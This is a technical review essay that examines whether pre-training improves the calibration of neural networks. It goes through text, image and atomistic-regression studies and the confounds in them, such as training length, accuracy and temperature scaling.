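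The largest difference appeared on HellaSWAG, a harder version of SWAG that none of the networks had trained on. RoBERTa's ECE was 11.93 per cent and Decomposable Attention's was 40.37 per cent, or 3.4 times as high. But ESIM, which also lacked BERT's kind of pre-training and was about as accurate as Decomposable Attention, had an ECE of 19.57 per cent, roughly half as high. Much of the 3.4-fold gap may therefore come from the design of the network or the way it was trained. The result also depends on the test examples, as RoBERTa's ECE was only 5.71 per cent on the half of the HellaSWAG data that Desai and Durrett set aside for development.

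The smaller networks had some pre-training too, because they started from GloVe word vectors, which were learned from a large body of text. Training also differed. BERT and RoBERTa were trained for at most three passes over the target data, stopping early if development set results got worse, while the smaller networks were trained with published code and its own settings.

Desai and Durrett compare RoBERTa with BERT, which is a closer match, and attribute RoBERTa's better calibration to its learned representations. But they fine-tuned RoBERTa with half the learning rate and twice the batch size, so the product of learning rate and number of updates was a quarter of BERT's for each pass through the data. They also used weight decay only for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's ECE was lower by 0.4 to 0.7 points on the three tasks before temperature scaling and by 0.1 to 0.3 points after it, so most of the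 difference came from the scale of the logits. They did not apply temperature scaling to the smaller networks, so the same check is missing for the comparison between those and the pre-trained networks, which matters most here.

### The same architecture from two starting points

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, removed the difference in architecture. They trained RoBERTa-base and another text network, T5-base, from both pre-trained and random weights. They show the results as charts and summarise the effect on ECE in words:

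| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training texts | ECE with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 2 | 6,920 | Lower |
| AG-News | What is a news article about? | 4 | 10,000 | Lower |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 373,067 | Hardly changed |
| Yahoo | What is a question about? | 10 | 126,000 | Hardly changed |

Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-training improves calibration only on the simpler datasets, but these are also less than a tenth the size of the harder ones. He, Girshick and Dollár found that pre-trained object detectors generalised better only when training data were scarce, and a smaller generalisation gap limits how overconfident a model can be. Dataset size could therefore explain the pattern as well as difficulty does. Training on 7,000 texts drawn from MNLI would help to separate the two explanations.

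The task format may also have favoured the pre-trained networks. Each text was put into a template such as "It was ___", and the network was trained to fill the gap with "good" or "bad". A pre-trained network has already been trained to fill gaps, while a randomly initialised one has to learn how to use the template. This method also keeps the pre-trained output layer, which was replaced in the image experiment, so any underconfidence or overconfidence in that layer carries over to the new task.

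It is unclear whether the two networks trained for equally long, because Chen and colleagues do not report the number of updates, learning rate or stopping rule for this comparison. The interpretation depends on all three. If both networks made the same number of updates, a lower ECE for the pre-trained network late in training would be evidence that pre-training does something besides saving time, because faster convergence alone would have raised its ECE. If training instead stopped when each network reached its best validation score, the pre-trained network probably made fewer passes over the data, and the optimisation explanation would account for its lower ECE.

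The comparison also did not control for accuracy. Even with equal training, a lower ECE on SST-2 could simply mean that the pre-trained network made fewer mistakes.

### Confidence in wrong predictions

On all four datasets, pre-training raised the average confidence of wrong predictions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks do not learn to be calibrated, since people may act on a confident mistake. It is a real practical problem, but it is compatible with a low ECE. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy, $r$ its average confidence when it is right and $w$ its average confidence when it is wrong. Then

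$$\text{average confidence} - a = (1-a)\,w - a\,(1-r)$$

The first term on the right is the excess confidence in mistakes, and the second is the missing confidence in correct predictions. Suppose a network trained from scratch is right 80 per cent of the time, with $r = 0.90$ and $w = 0.70$. It is overconfident by 6 points. If a pre-trained network is right 94 per cent of the time, with $r = 0.98$ and $w = 0.85$, it is more confident in its mistakes but makes far fewer of them, so it is overconfident by only about 3 points.

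Even a perfectly calibrated network can assign high confidence to its mistakes. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95 and is right 95 per cent of the time, its average confidence in its mistakes is also 0.95. To lower this average without losing calibration, the network has to assign lower confidence to the inputs it is more likely to get wrong. Average confidence in mistakes therefore depends heavily on refinement.

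In the paper's experiments, RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI had an average confidence of 96.2 per cent and an accuracy of 85.9 per cent. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.90 per cent, but its average confidence in wrong predictions fell only from 87 to 72 per cent.

These figures also show how much calibration depends on fine-tuning. RoBERTa was overconfident by ten points on MNLI in this experiment. When Desai and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and tested it on MNLI, its ECE was only 3.62 per cent, although its accuracy was lower, at 78.8 per cent. Both experiments started from the same kind of pre-trained network, so pre-training evidently does not determine on its own how well calibrated the final classifier will be. The training schedule may not be responsible for the difference, because the training data, template and test examples also differed.

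### Under-fitted and over-fitted networks

Chen and colleagues explain their results by dividing the fitting of the training data into an under-fitted state and an over-fitted state. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE falls or grows depending on whether accuracy or confidence rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has levelled off but confidence continues to rise, so ECE grows steadily.

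The rule for the under-fitted state applies only to overconfident networks. A network with an accuracy of 70 per cent and an average confidence of 60 per cent is underconfident, so a faster rise in confidence would improve its calibration.

Longer training moves a network from under-fitting to over-fitting, but other changes can do the same. Chen and colleagues left the pre-trained weights unchanged and trained only adapters, small modules inserted between the layers. Widening the adapters from 1 to 1,024 units barely changed accuracy but raised confidence and ECE. In another test, they trained only soft prompts, a few artificial input vectors. Adding more soft prompts raised accuracy and confidence at nearly the same rate, and ECE fell. The adapters were evidently powerful enough to over-fit the task, while the soft prompts were still under-fitting it.

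They treat pre-training as another change of this kind. It helps a network fit the target task, so it should improve calibration while accuracy can still improve and harm calibration after that. On this view, the effect of pre-training on calibration depends on the stage of fitting. This is close to the optimisation explanation, but features may matter too, because better features can raise the level at which accuracy stops improving.

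### Why the result differs from the one on images

Chen and colleagues say their findings partly contradict those of Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, and give two reasons. The first is that the earlier tests used datasets on which accuracy was still far from its limit, so the networks were still under-fitted and had not yet become overconfident. The second is that those tests did not measure confidence in wrong predictions.

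Their example for the first reason is BIG-bench, a collection of hard language tasks on which larger models were better calibrated. That example concerns model size, not pre-training. The image networks trained from scratch probably trained long enough to over-fit, while the fine-tuned ones, on their much shorter schedule, may well have stopped before that point. If so, the 2019 experiment compared an over-fitted network with an under-fitted one. This would explain the large gap in calibration, but the explanation would not apply to a test in which both networks were under-fitted.

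The pattern across datasets is also hard to reconcile with their reasoning. If pre-training helped only where accuracy had room to grow, it should have helped most on hard tasks. The image experiment fits this prediction, with the largest gain on CIFAR-100 rather than the easier CIFAR-10. On text, however, ECE fell on the two simpler datasets and hardly changed on the harder MNLI and Yahoo.

The paper compares this pattern with its tests of model size, but the two only partly match. Larger versions of T5 had lower ECE on SST-2 and MNLI but higher ECE on Yahoo, whereas pre-training did not improve calibration on MNLI. One possible reason is that a randomly initialised network can be well calibrated because it has learned little. If it gets 40 per cent of MNLI pairs right with an average confidence of about 40 per cent, its ECE may be low, and pre-training could double its accuracy without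 reducing its ECE.

The second reason is correct but is not a contradiction, because pre-training can lower calibration error and raise confidence in mistakes at the same time, as the formula above shows. Hendrycks and colleagues claimed only that pre-training lowered calibration error, and Chen and colleagues also found this on two of the four text datasets.

### Two regression studies from 2026

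Two relevant studies from October 2026 concern regression networks that predict the energies of systems of atoms, rather than classifiers. Such a network outputs a number and an estimate of its error instead of a class and a probability, and it is calibrated if the estimated errors are as large as the actual ones.

In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, the study already described, pre-training improved the ranking of errors but sped up the loss of calibration. The probable mechanism resembles the growth of logits in a classifier. For a prediction with error $e$ and estimated variance $\sigma^2$, the training loss is, apart from a constant,

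$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2 = e^2$, so the network learns to estimate the size of its errors on the training data. As it fits those data more closely, these errors and the estimates both shrink, even if the errors on new data stay the same. If training errors fall to a tenth of the test errors, the estimated variance is a hundredth of the squared test error. A pre-trained network can fit the training data sooner, so it can also start to underestimate its test errors sooner.

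The training schedules were not matched. The networks trained from scratch ran for 300 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.01, and the pre-trained ones ran for 100 epochs at 0.001. The product of epochs and learning rate was 30 times smaller for the pre-trained networks, but their noise estimates lost more calibration. In the 2019 image experiment, by contrast, the group with the smaller product was better calibrated.

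The results are more favourable to pre-training if training stops early. The researchers kept the version of each network with the best validation loss, which came after a median of 60 to 67 epochs from scratch but only two epochs of fine-tuning. The table gives the calibration error of these versions, defined as the average gap between estimated variance and squared error, divided by the estimated variance:

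| Test data | From scratch | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar systems | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Unfamiliar systems | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Familiar energies | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Unfamiliar energies | 1.64 | 2.97 |

With early stopping, the pre-trained networks were slightly better calibrated on three of the four test sets. The benefit depended on when training stopped, as the optimisation explanation predicts. But pre-training also improved accuracy, roughly halving the typical error on familiar energies from 15.6 to 7.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The pre-training data also included the same arrangements of atoms as the later training set, with less accurate energies, so the network had processed them more often than "two epochs" implies.

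In the other study, *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) found almost no difference in calibration. They froze a pre-trained energy predictor and added a small model that estimates its errors from its features. They compared two versions of this small model, one pre-trained and fine-tuned and the other built from the target data alone. Both used the same energy predictor. The target data were 2,651 and 987 energies of organic molecules binding to surfaces.

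Across 12 combinations of dataset, energy predictor and estimation method, the fine-tuned models ranked errors significantly better than those trained from scratch in five cases and never significantly worse. Calibration did not differ significantly. Schmid and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to conformal prediction, a recalibration step that rescales all the uncertainty estimates by one factor so that the error ranges cover the intended share of errors in a held-out set.

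This recalibration step could have removed a real difference in calibration, as temperature scaling can between classifiers. In a separate test on data similar to the training set, it reduced one method's miscalibration by more than 90 per cent. There is also some sign of a difference in the main comparison, where some models trained from scratch on the smaller dataset ended up with unusually wide error ranges, probably because they were overconfident before recalibration and needed a large correction. Equal calibration after this step therefore does not show that pre-training had no effect before it.

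Because the energy predictor was frozen, its accuracy was the same in both groups, which is rare in these comparisons. But its learned features were the same too, so the experiment cannot test whether such features improve calibration. The four studies differ in what they held equal:

| Study | Architecture | Training length | Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and Durrett | Different | At most 3 passes for the pre-trained networks, separate settings for the others | Separate settings | 2 to 36 points higher with pre-training |
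| Chen and colleagues | Same | Unclear | Unclear | Free to differ |
| *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* | Same | 300 epochs from scratch, 100 of fine-tuning | 0.01 from scratch, 0.001 in fine-tuning | Higher with pre-training |
| Schmid and colleagues | Same methods, but with settings such as ensemble size chosen separately | Unclear | Lower in fine-tuning than in pre-training, unclear from scratch | Same |

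None of them reports calibration at equal training loss.

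## Does more or better-matched pre-training give better calibration?

Networks that start from pre-trained weights differ from those that start from random weights in their features, their speed of convergence and usually their training schedule, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the features. Comparing pre-trained networks with each other avoids part of this problem. If the learned features improve calibration, pre-training on more images, or on images closer to the target task, should lower the final network's calibration error even when fine-tuning stays the same.

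If better pre-training only made fine-tuning faster, the ECE after a fixed number of passes should be higher once overconfidence has set in. Better calibration under a fixed schedule would therefore be evidence that better features help. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because even the smallest amount of pre-training may have produced good enough features, or faster fine-tuning may have harmed calibration as much as better features helped it.

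### More pre-training images

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training for BiT, a family of residual networks. They compared versions pre-trained on ImageNet itself, on ImageNet-21k, which is the full ImageNet collection with about 21,000 classes, and on JFT-300, an internal Google dataset. All versions then went through fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet test images after temperature scaling, for a small version with 25.5 million weights and a large one with 388 million:

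| Pre-training set | Images | ECE, small network | ECE, large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The small network's ECE barely changed when the number of images grew more than 200-fold. The large network had its lowest ECE with the most images but its highest with the middle number, so there is no steady trend. Minderer and colleagues also found no consistent effect before temperature scaling.

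Accuracy, by contrast, rose consistently with the amount of data, especially in larger networks. The extra images must have produced better features for recognising ImageNet classes, but calibration did not improve. This is evidence against a simple version of the representation explanation, in which whatever makes features more useful for the task also makes confidence more reliable.

The test could have missed a small effect, though. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins and 40,000 images, so each bin held 400. A perfectly calibrated network with a confidence of 0.9 on every image would have a measured ECE of about 0.012 by chance, not far below the small network's 0.0185. They also prove, for a squared version of the ECE, that this chance error shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 per cent. More accurate networks therefore get a slightly lower measured ECE for the same true calibration,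 so their true calibration may have worsened while the measured value stayed flat. Among BiT networks, whether ECE rose or fell with classification error depended on the number of bins.

All of these networks were pre-trained, so the table only compares more pre-training with less. It would look the same if the first million images already brought the full benefit. But the network with the least pre-training was pre-trained only on ImageNet, which is also the target dataset, so it resembles a network trained from scratch on ImageNet for longer. If features from additional images mattered for calibration here, this network's calibration should have differed noticeably from the others', and it did not. This result may not carry over to a task with a few thousand images, because ImageNet is a large target dataset, and He and colleagues found that pre-training helps object detectors least when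 target data are plentiful.

Before temperature scaling, BiT was better calibrated than the ordinarily trained networks that Guo and colleagues measured on ImageNet in 2017. Minderer and colleagues report that after temperature scaling, BiT's results agree with the older ones for residual networks. The two generations therefore seem to have differed mainly in the scale of their logits, although a comparison across papers cannot rule out other differences in training.

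### Longer pre-training

The three versions of BiT were also pre-trained for different lengths of time. To separate the effect of training length from that of dataset size, Minderer and colleagues pre-trained more networks on parts of ImageNet-21k and JFT-300. They varied either the number of images or the number of updates and held the other constant. Each network had its own complete learning-rate schedule, and all used the same fine-tuning recipe.

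The number of images again had little consistent effect. Longer pre-training made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. For the large network, classification error fell from 23.2 to 17.6 per cent, while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

The representation explanation predicts the opposite, since the longer pre-trained network had more useful features. Faster convergence would produce a change in the observed direction. Confirming that explanation would require the training losses after fine-tuning, which would show whether the longer pre-trained networks had fitted the ImageNet labels more closely. ImageNet-21k probably also contains many of the target images, so in some runs longer pre-training may have repeated the target data more often.

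The network pre-trained for longer is more accurate, and it is still the better choice for most users. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost of a system that either accepts a prediction and risks a mistake, or refers the image to a person at a fixed cost. In most settings, the more accurate network had the lower total cost despite its higher ECE.

### The case for architecture

Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture probably matters more than the amount of pre-training. Within most families of networks, larger members were more accurate but had a higher ECE after temperature scaling. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, and changing BiT's size or pre-training never closed this gap. Minderer and colleagues speculate that vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were the two best-calibrated families partly because they do not rely on convolutions,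 the small filters that a residual network applies across the whole image.

This argument by elimination rules out size and the amount of pre-training, but the families also differed in other parts of the training recipe. The kind of pre-training may matter even if the amount does not. SimCLR and BiT are both residual networks, but SimCLR learned from images without labels and was worse calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy. Networks pre-trained on noisy social-media hashtags also tended to be worse calibrated than residual networks trained on ordinary labels.

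### Calibration under distribution shift

The case for pre-training is stronger when the test data differ from the training data. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy and $k$ its average confidence on familiar data, and let $a'$ and $k'$ be the same quantities on shifted data. Then

$$k' - a' = (k - a) + \bigl[(a - a') - (k - k')\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the overconfidence on familiar data, and the bracketed term is how much more accuracy falls than confidence does. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and average confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.70, overconfidence grows from 2 to 15 percentage points.

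Pre-training can lower calibration error on shifted data by keeping accuracy high, by making confidence fall further on unfamiliar images, or by leaving the network underconfident to begin with. A network that makes fewer mistakes has better features, but its confidence doesn't necessarily match its accuracy more closely. A network that starts out underconfident may just have smaller logits.

Minderer and colleagues tested calibration under distribution shift with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with distortions such as blur and noise at five levels of severity. Classification error and ECE both generally rose with severity. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on undistorted images, but better calibrated under strong distortion in most model families. Accuracy and calibration were also strongly correlated across the shifted datasets, as one would expect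 if mistakes were the main source of overconfidence.

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pre-trained networks on datasets that contain several kinds of image, such as photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same objects. They left one kind out of fine-tuning and tested the networks on it. The ECE on that kind fell as networks became larger, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights. It also tended to fall when the same architecture had been pre-trained on more images.

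The second result is more useful because it comes from varying pre-training while keeping the network design fixed. It does not contradict BiT's flat ECE, which was measured on undistorted ImageNet photographs. More pre-training images may do little for calibration on familiar data but help when the test images change.

The trend had exceptions. EfficientNets, a family designed by automated search for high ImageNet accuracy, were worse calibrated than expected after fine-tuning, and newer training recipes for residual networks did not always lower the ECE. Vision transformers pre-trained with labels did better than those pre-trained without them, which matches the earlier comparison of BiT with SimCLR. Naganuma and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network pre-trained on pairs of images and text, without fine-tuning, and found that its calibration was worse with larger image encoders.

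These tests held only part of the fine-tuning constant. Every network received 5,000 updates with a batch size of 32, but Naganuma and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each one, from values between 0.0001 and 0.5. The product of updates and learning rate could therefore differ up to 5,000-fold between two networks. If the better pre-trained networks did best with low learning rates, they also trained less by this measure, and the optimisation explanation could account for part of their advantage.

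### How much of the improvement is accuracy?

In tests by Naganuma and colleagues, larger networks and larger pre-training sets also raised accuracy under shift. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects, they report that a 50-layer residual network classified 60.5 per cent of the unfamiliar images correctly, while a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, classified 77.2 per cent correctly. If both networks had the same average confidence, the difference in accuracy alone would make the residual network 16.7 percentage points more overconfident.

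Naganuma and colleagues also advise comparing ECE mainly between accurate networks, because one that has learned almost nothing can have a low ECE too.

Matching the networks' accuracy on familiar images would not remove the influence of accuracy, because a pre-trained network and one trained from scratch could still differ in accuracy, and so in overconfidence, on shifted images. On the familiar kinds of image in OfficeHome, the same two networks were only 3.4 points apart, at 89.0 and 92.4 per cent. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) studied effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on familiar data would predict. They found it in pre-trained networks during fine-tuning but not in randomly initialised ones.

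Such a difference would still be an effect of the features, because the networks do equally well on the original task. But it would come from making fewer mistakes on the shifted data. Testing whether pre-training also makes confidence more informative would require comparing networks that are equally accurate on that data.

### Foundation models and networks trained from scratch

Comparisons among pre-trained networks cannot show what happens without pre-training. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied 420 networks, some pre-trained and some not. The eight tasks ranged from recognising animals in photographs to grading eye disease, and the shifted test data came from sources such as other hospitals, scanners or regions. They trained six architectures from scratch and, for each task, fine-tuned four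 or five foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data for many uses).

The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated under shift with every recalibration method tested. Desai and Durrett had found something similar on text, where RoBERTa's ECE outside its training domain was well below the smaller networks'.

The image study made a stricter comparison, because its networks trained from scratch had also been recalibrated with a strong method. This method chooses a separate temperature for each image and fits its settings partly on pictures of textures, which serve as examples of input unrelated to the task. The remaining gap is therefore unlikely to come from logits that are too large overall.

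Foundation models are often larger than the networks they are compared with, so size could explain their better calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this by comparing two vision transformers of the same size, one trained from scratch and one pre-trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels. The pre-trained transformer was better calibrated. Among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to worsen with size. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the foundation models' advantage, although the direct comparison used only one pair of networks.

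Neither that pair nor the main comparison was matched on accuracy. Transformers trained from scratch usually need a lot of data to become accurate, and one of the tasks, Living17, has fewer than 38,000 training images. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement in the Brier score reflects better classification, and the same may be true of the improvement in ECE. The study is therefore good evidence that pre-training helps in practice, but much weaker evidence that it improves confidence estimates beyond what better accuracy would explain.

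Training length could also have contributed. For the networks trained from scratch, Roschewitz and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. If they chose checkpoints for the fine-tuned foundation models in the same way, those models probably reached their best accuracy after fewer passes through the data and had less time to become overconfident. Recalibration would have corrected much of that overconfidence, but not any harm that long training had done to the features.

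They also trained networks from scratch with label smoothing, which moves a little probability in the training labels from the correct class to the others, and with a penalty on very confident outputs. Before recalibration, this combination halved the ECE under shift on two of the tasks compared with ordinary cross-entropy, while accuracy stayed about the same. A change in average confidence can evidently reduce the ECE under shift substantially, so a lower value is not in itself a sign of better features.

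The foundation models were also better calibrated on familiar data, where the amount of pre-training had made no difference to BiT's calibration. The small size of the target datasets may explain this. Most of the eight tasks had about 35,000 to 272,000 training images, far fewer than the 1.3 million in ImageNet, and a network trained from scratch on less data usually has a larger generalisation gap.

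Fine-tuned networks predict better than networks trained from scratch, but they can still be poorly calibrated and fail to detect difficult distribution shifts, according to *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*. Even a low ECE on familiar data does not guarantee good calibration on new data. Bihani and Rayz point out in *The Reliability Paradox* that fine-tuned language models often rely on shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. Confidence based on a shortcut can match accuracy on familiar text and be far too high on new text.

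### Pre-training on a different kind of data

Varying the relevance of the pre-training data tests the role of learned features more directly than varying its quantity, because a network can pre-train on millions of images and still learn little that the target task needs. In *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, Mohta and Raffel (2021) followed up Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment and found that pre-training improves calibration less when the pre-training and target tasks come from different domains. This shift is between pre-training and fine-tuning, whereas the earlier examples concerned a shift between training and testing.

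The representation explanation easily accounts for this. Features learned from everyday photographs may separate cats from lorries but not healthy from diseased tissue. If they don't separate the tissue, the network makes more mistakes on new images and has less information to tell clear cases from ambiguous ones.

Slower convergence can account for it too, because poorly matched pre-training can harm calibration just by making training longer. Suppose a network with well-matched pre-training needs ten passes over the target data to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and one with poorly matched pre-training needs 50. In the earlier two-class example, a network with this accuracy was perfectly calibrated when its score size was ln 9, or 2.2. If both networks have this score size after ten passes and their scores grow with the logarithm of training time, the second network's score size is about 3.8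 after 50 passes. Its confidence is then 0.978 and its ECE is 0.078.

Training both networks for the same number of passes would help distinguish the two explanations. If training length were the cause, the poorly matched network would end up less overconfident because it converges more slowly. If the benefit of pre-training still shrank as the pre-training data became less similar to the target data, the learned features would be the more likely cause.

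How much a mismatch slows training is also uncertain. When Neyshabur and colleagues shuffled blocks of the target images, pre-training kept its speed advantage even where it lost much of its accuracy advantage. If a change of domain has the same effect, the network still fits its training labels quickly but generalises worse, and the loss of calibration comes from the features.

Networks can be well calibrated even when the pre-training and target domains are far apart. Naganuma and colleagues also fine-tuned their networks on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue that look nothing like the pre-training photographs. All of the networks reached more than 90 per cent accuracy on images from an unfamiliar hospital, with an ECE near zero. The task is comparatively easy and has over 450,000 images, so the networks made few errors on which they could be overconfident. Testing whether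 better-matched pre-training improves calibration therefore requires a target task on which the networks still make a fair number of errors.

### When recent networks are underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several recent image networks are underconfident on familiar data, whereas most of the evidence so far comes from studies that treat overconfidence as the problem, so that anything that lowers confidence looks like an improvement. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt had 86.2 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8 per cent accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. Most of the ConvNeXt's miscalibration therefore came from logits that were too small in scale.

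The amount of pre-training data cannot explain the difference between these two networks. The ConvNeXt was pre-trained on ImageNet-22k and the transformer on ImageNet-21k, and Naganuma and colleagues count about 14 million images in each. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pre-training data, augmentation and regularisation as possible causes of the underconfidence, but say they did not separate them. The training recipe is a plausible cause, because in the 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues the only strongly underconfident model family was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

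Underconfidence also changes how shift affects calibration. Hekler and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. The ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Under the formula for shifted data, an underconfident network's calibration can improve if its accuracy falls further than its confidence. Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77, and a shift lowers these to 0.76 and 0.72. Its underconfidence shrinks from 9 points to 4. Its confidence still responded too weakly to the shift, as it does in an overconfident network, but the initial underconfidence hid the problem.

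Recalibration can then make calibration worse. If temperature scaling had first raised the average confidence in this example to 0.86, and the same shift had lowered it by 5 points to 0.81, the network would have been overconfident by 5 points, slightly worse than before. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, a recent transformer. On the two most severe levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034. Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect in their underconfident family, whose apparent improvement under shift disappeared after temperature scaling.

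Comparing ECE alone can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same pre-trained network. Its ECE may be higher than a scratch network's on familiar images and lower on shifted ones just because its average confidence is lower on both. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy alongside the ECE would reveal this. That difference would also matter for the optimisation explanation, which assumes that training for too long harms calibration. If a network is underconfident, further training that enlarges the logits could improve its calibration on familiar data.

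Hekler and colleagues found a different pattern on medical images. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer and fine-tuned them on breast ultrasound, chest x-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The two convolutional designs were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier suggestion that avoiding convolutions improves calibration. When they distorted the skin photographs, ECE rose with classification error for every architecture, including the recent ones whose ECE had fallen under shift on ImageNet.

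Hekler and colleagues infer that the earlier robustness came from how the networks were trained, particularly from extensive pre-training on similar images, rather than from their architecture. Mohta and Raffel also found that the relevance of the pre-training data matters. But the move to medical images also changed the number of classes, the amount of target data and the training recipe. If the new fine-tuning removed the networks' initial underconfidence, ECE would again have risen under distortion, even with pre-trained features that suited the medical images perfectly.

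## Does preserving pre-trained features preserve calibration?

Fine-tuning changes the features a network learned in pre-training, and good features may be lost. If the network's confidence is reliable because of those features, protecting them during fine-tuning should lower the calibration error. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) tested this in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, using RoBERTa, one of the text networks that Desai and Durrett had studied.

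### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

They began with RoBERTa's pre-training task, predicting hidden words, in which every entry in the vocabulary is a class. The table compares RoBERTa's ECE, in per cent, on that task before fine-tuning with its ECE as a classifier of the same kinds of text after fine-tuning. RoBERTa learned the classification task only from the familiar dataset in each pair. The task in TwitterPPDB, the one new dataset, is to judge whether two tweets mean the same thing.

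| Texts | Role in fine-tuning | Predicting words, 15% hidden | Predicting words, 50% hidden | Classifying after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Familiar | 2.99 | 5.80 | 2.21 |
| MNLI | Unfamiliar | 2.68 | 5.65 | 4.06 |
| QQP | Familiar | 4.23 | 6.19 | 2.44 |
| TwitterPPDB | Unfamiliar | 7.52 | 10.12 | 10.09 |
| SWAG | Familiar | 5.67 | 6.88 | 1.38 |
| HellaSWAG | Unfamiliar | 3.18 | 4.82 | 8.80 |

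Although pre-training hid 15 per cent of the words, the expected calibration error rose only moderately when half were missing. He, Chen and Zhu conclude that the pre-trained features represent uncertainty well across many kinds of text, and that fine-tuning destroys this property.

The figures only partly support the conclusion. On the familiar datasets, the fine-tuned classifier had a lower ECE than the word predictor, so any loss of calibration appears only on unfamiliar text. The two tasks are also too different to compare directly. Fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicts words, and the new layer may not produce reliable class probabilities from the same features, even if the word probabilities were reliable.

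They then followed RoBERTa through fine-tuning on QQP. As training went on, its average confidence rose on QQP, on TwitterPPDB and on passages from Wikipedia, which contain no pair of questions to compare. It was most confident on the Wikipedia passages throughout training, reaching nearly 100 per cent after three passes through the training data. These passages have no correct label, so ECE can't be calculated for them, but a classifier should have low confidence on them.

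Fine-tuning also changed the network's features. Before fine-tuning, a two-dimensional map of the features showed texts from different sources in separate groups, but afterwards the groups were much harder to tell apart. If a network represents an encyclopaedia passage and a pair of questions in much the same way, its last layer has little basis for assigning lower confidence to the passage.

According to He, Chen and Zhu, neither early stopping nor temperature scaling solves this problem. The network was never less confident on Wikipedia than on the questions at any point in the run. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two inputs receives the higher confidence, so it cannot make the network less confident on the unfamiliar passages than on the questions.

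### Methods that limit the change

The main experiment compared ordinary fine-tuning with methods that keep the network closer to its pre-trained state:

- Adapters, LoRA and prefix tuning leave the pre-trained weights unchanged and train a small number of extra ones. Adapters are small modules between the layers, LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the attention layers.
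- Decay towards the pre-trained weights $w_0$ adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$ to the loss.
- Mixout sets a random 90 per cent of the weights back to their pre-trained values at each update.
- Joint training makes the network go on predicting hidden words while it learns to classify. One version uses the text of the target task. The other uses Wikipedia and teaches the network to reproduce the pre-trained network's probabilities for the hidden words.

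Every method made three passes over the target data. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the unfamiliar dataset second in each pair:

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
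| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Decay towards pre-trained weights | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint training, target text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
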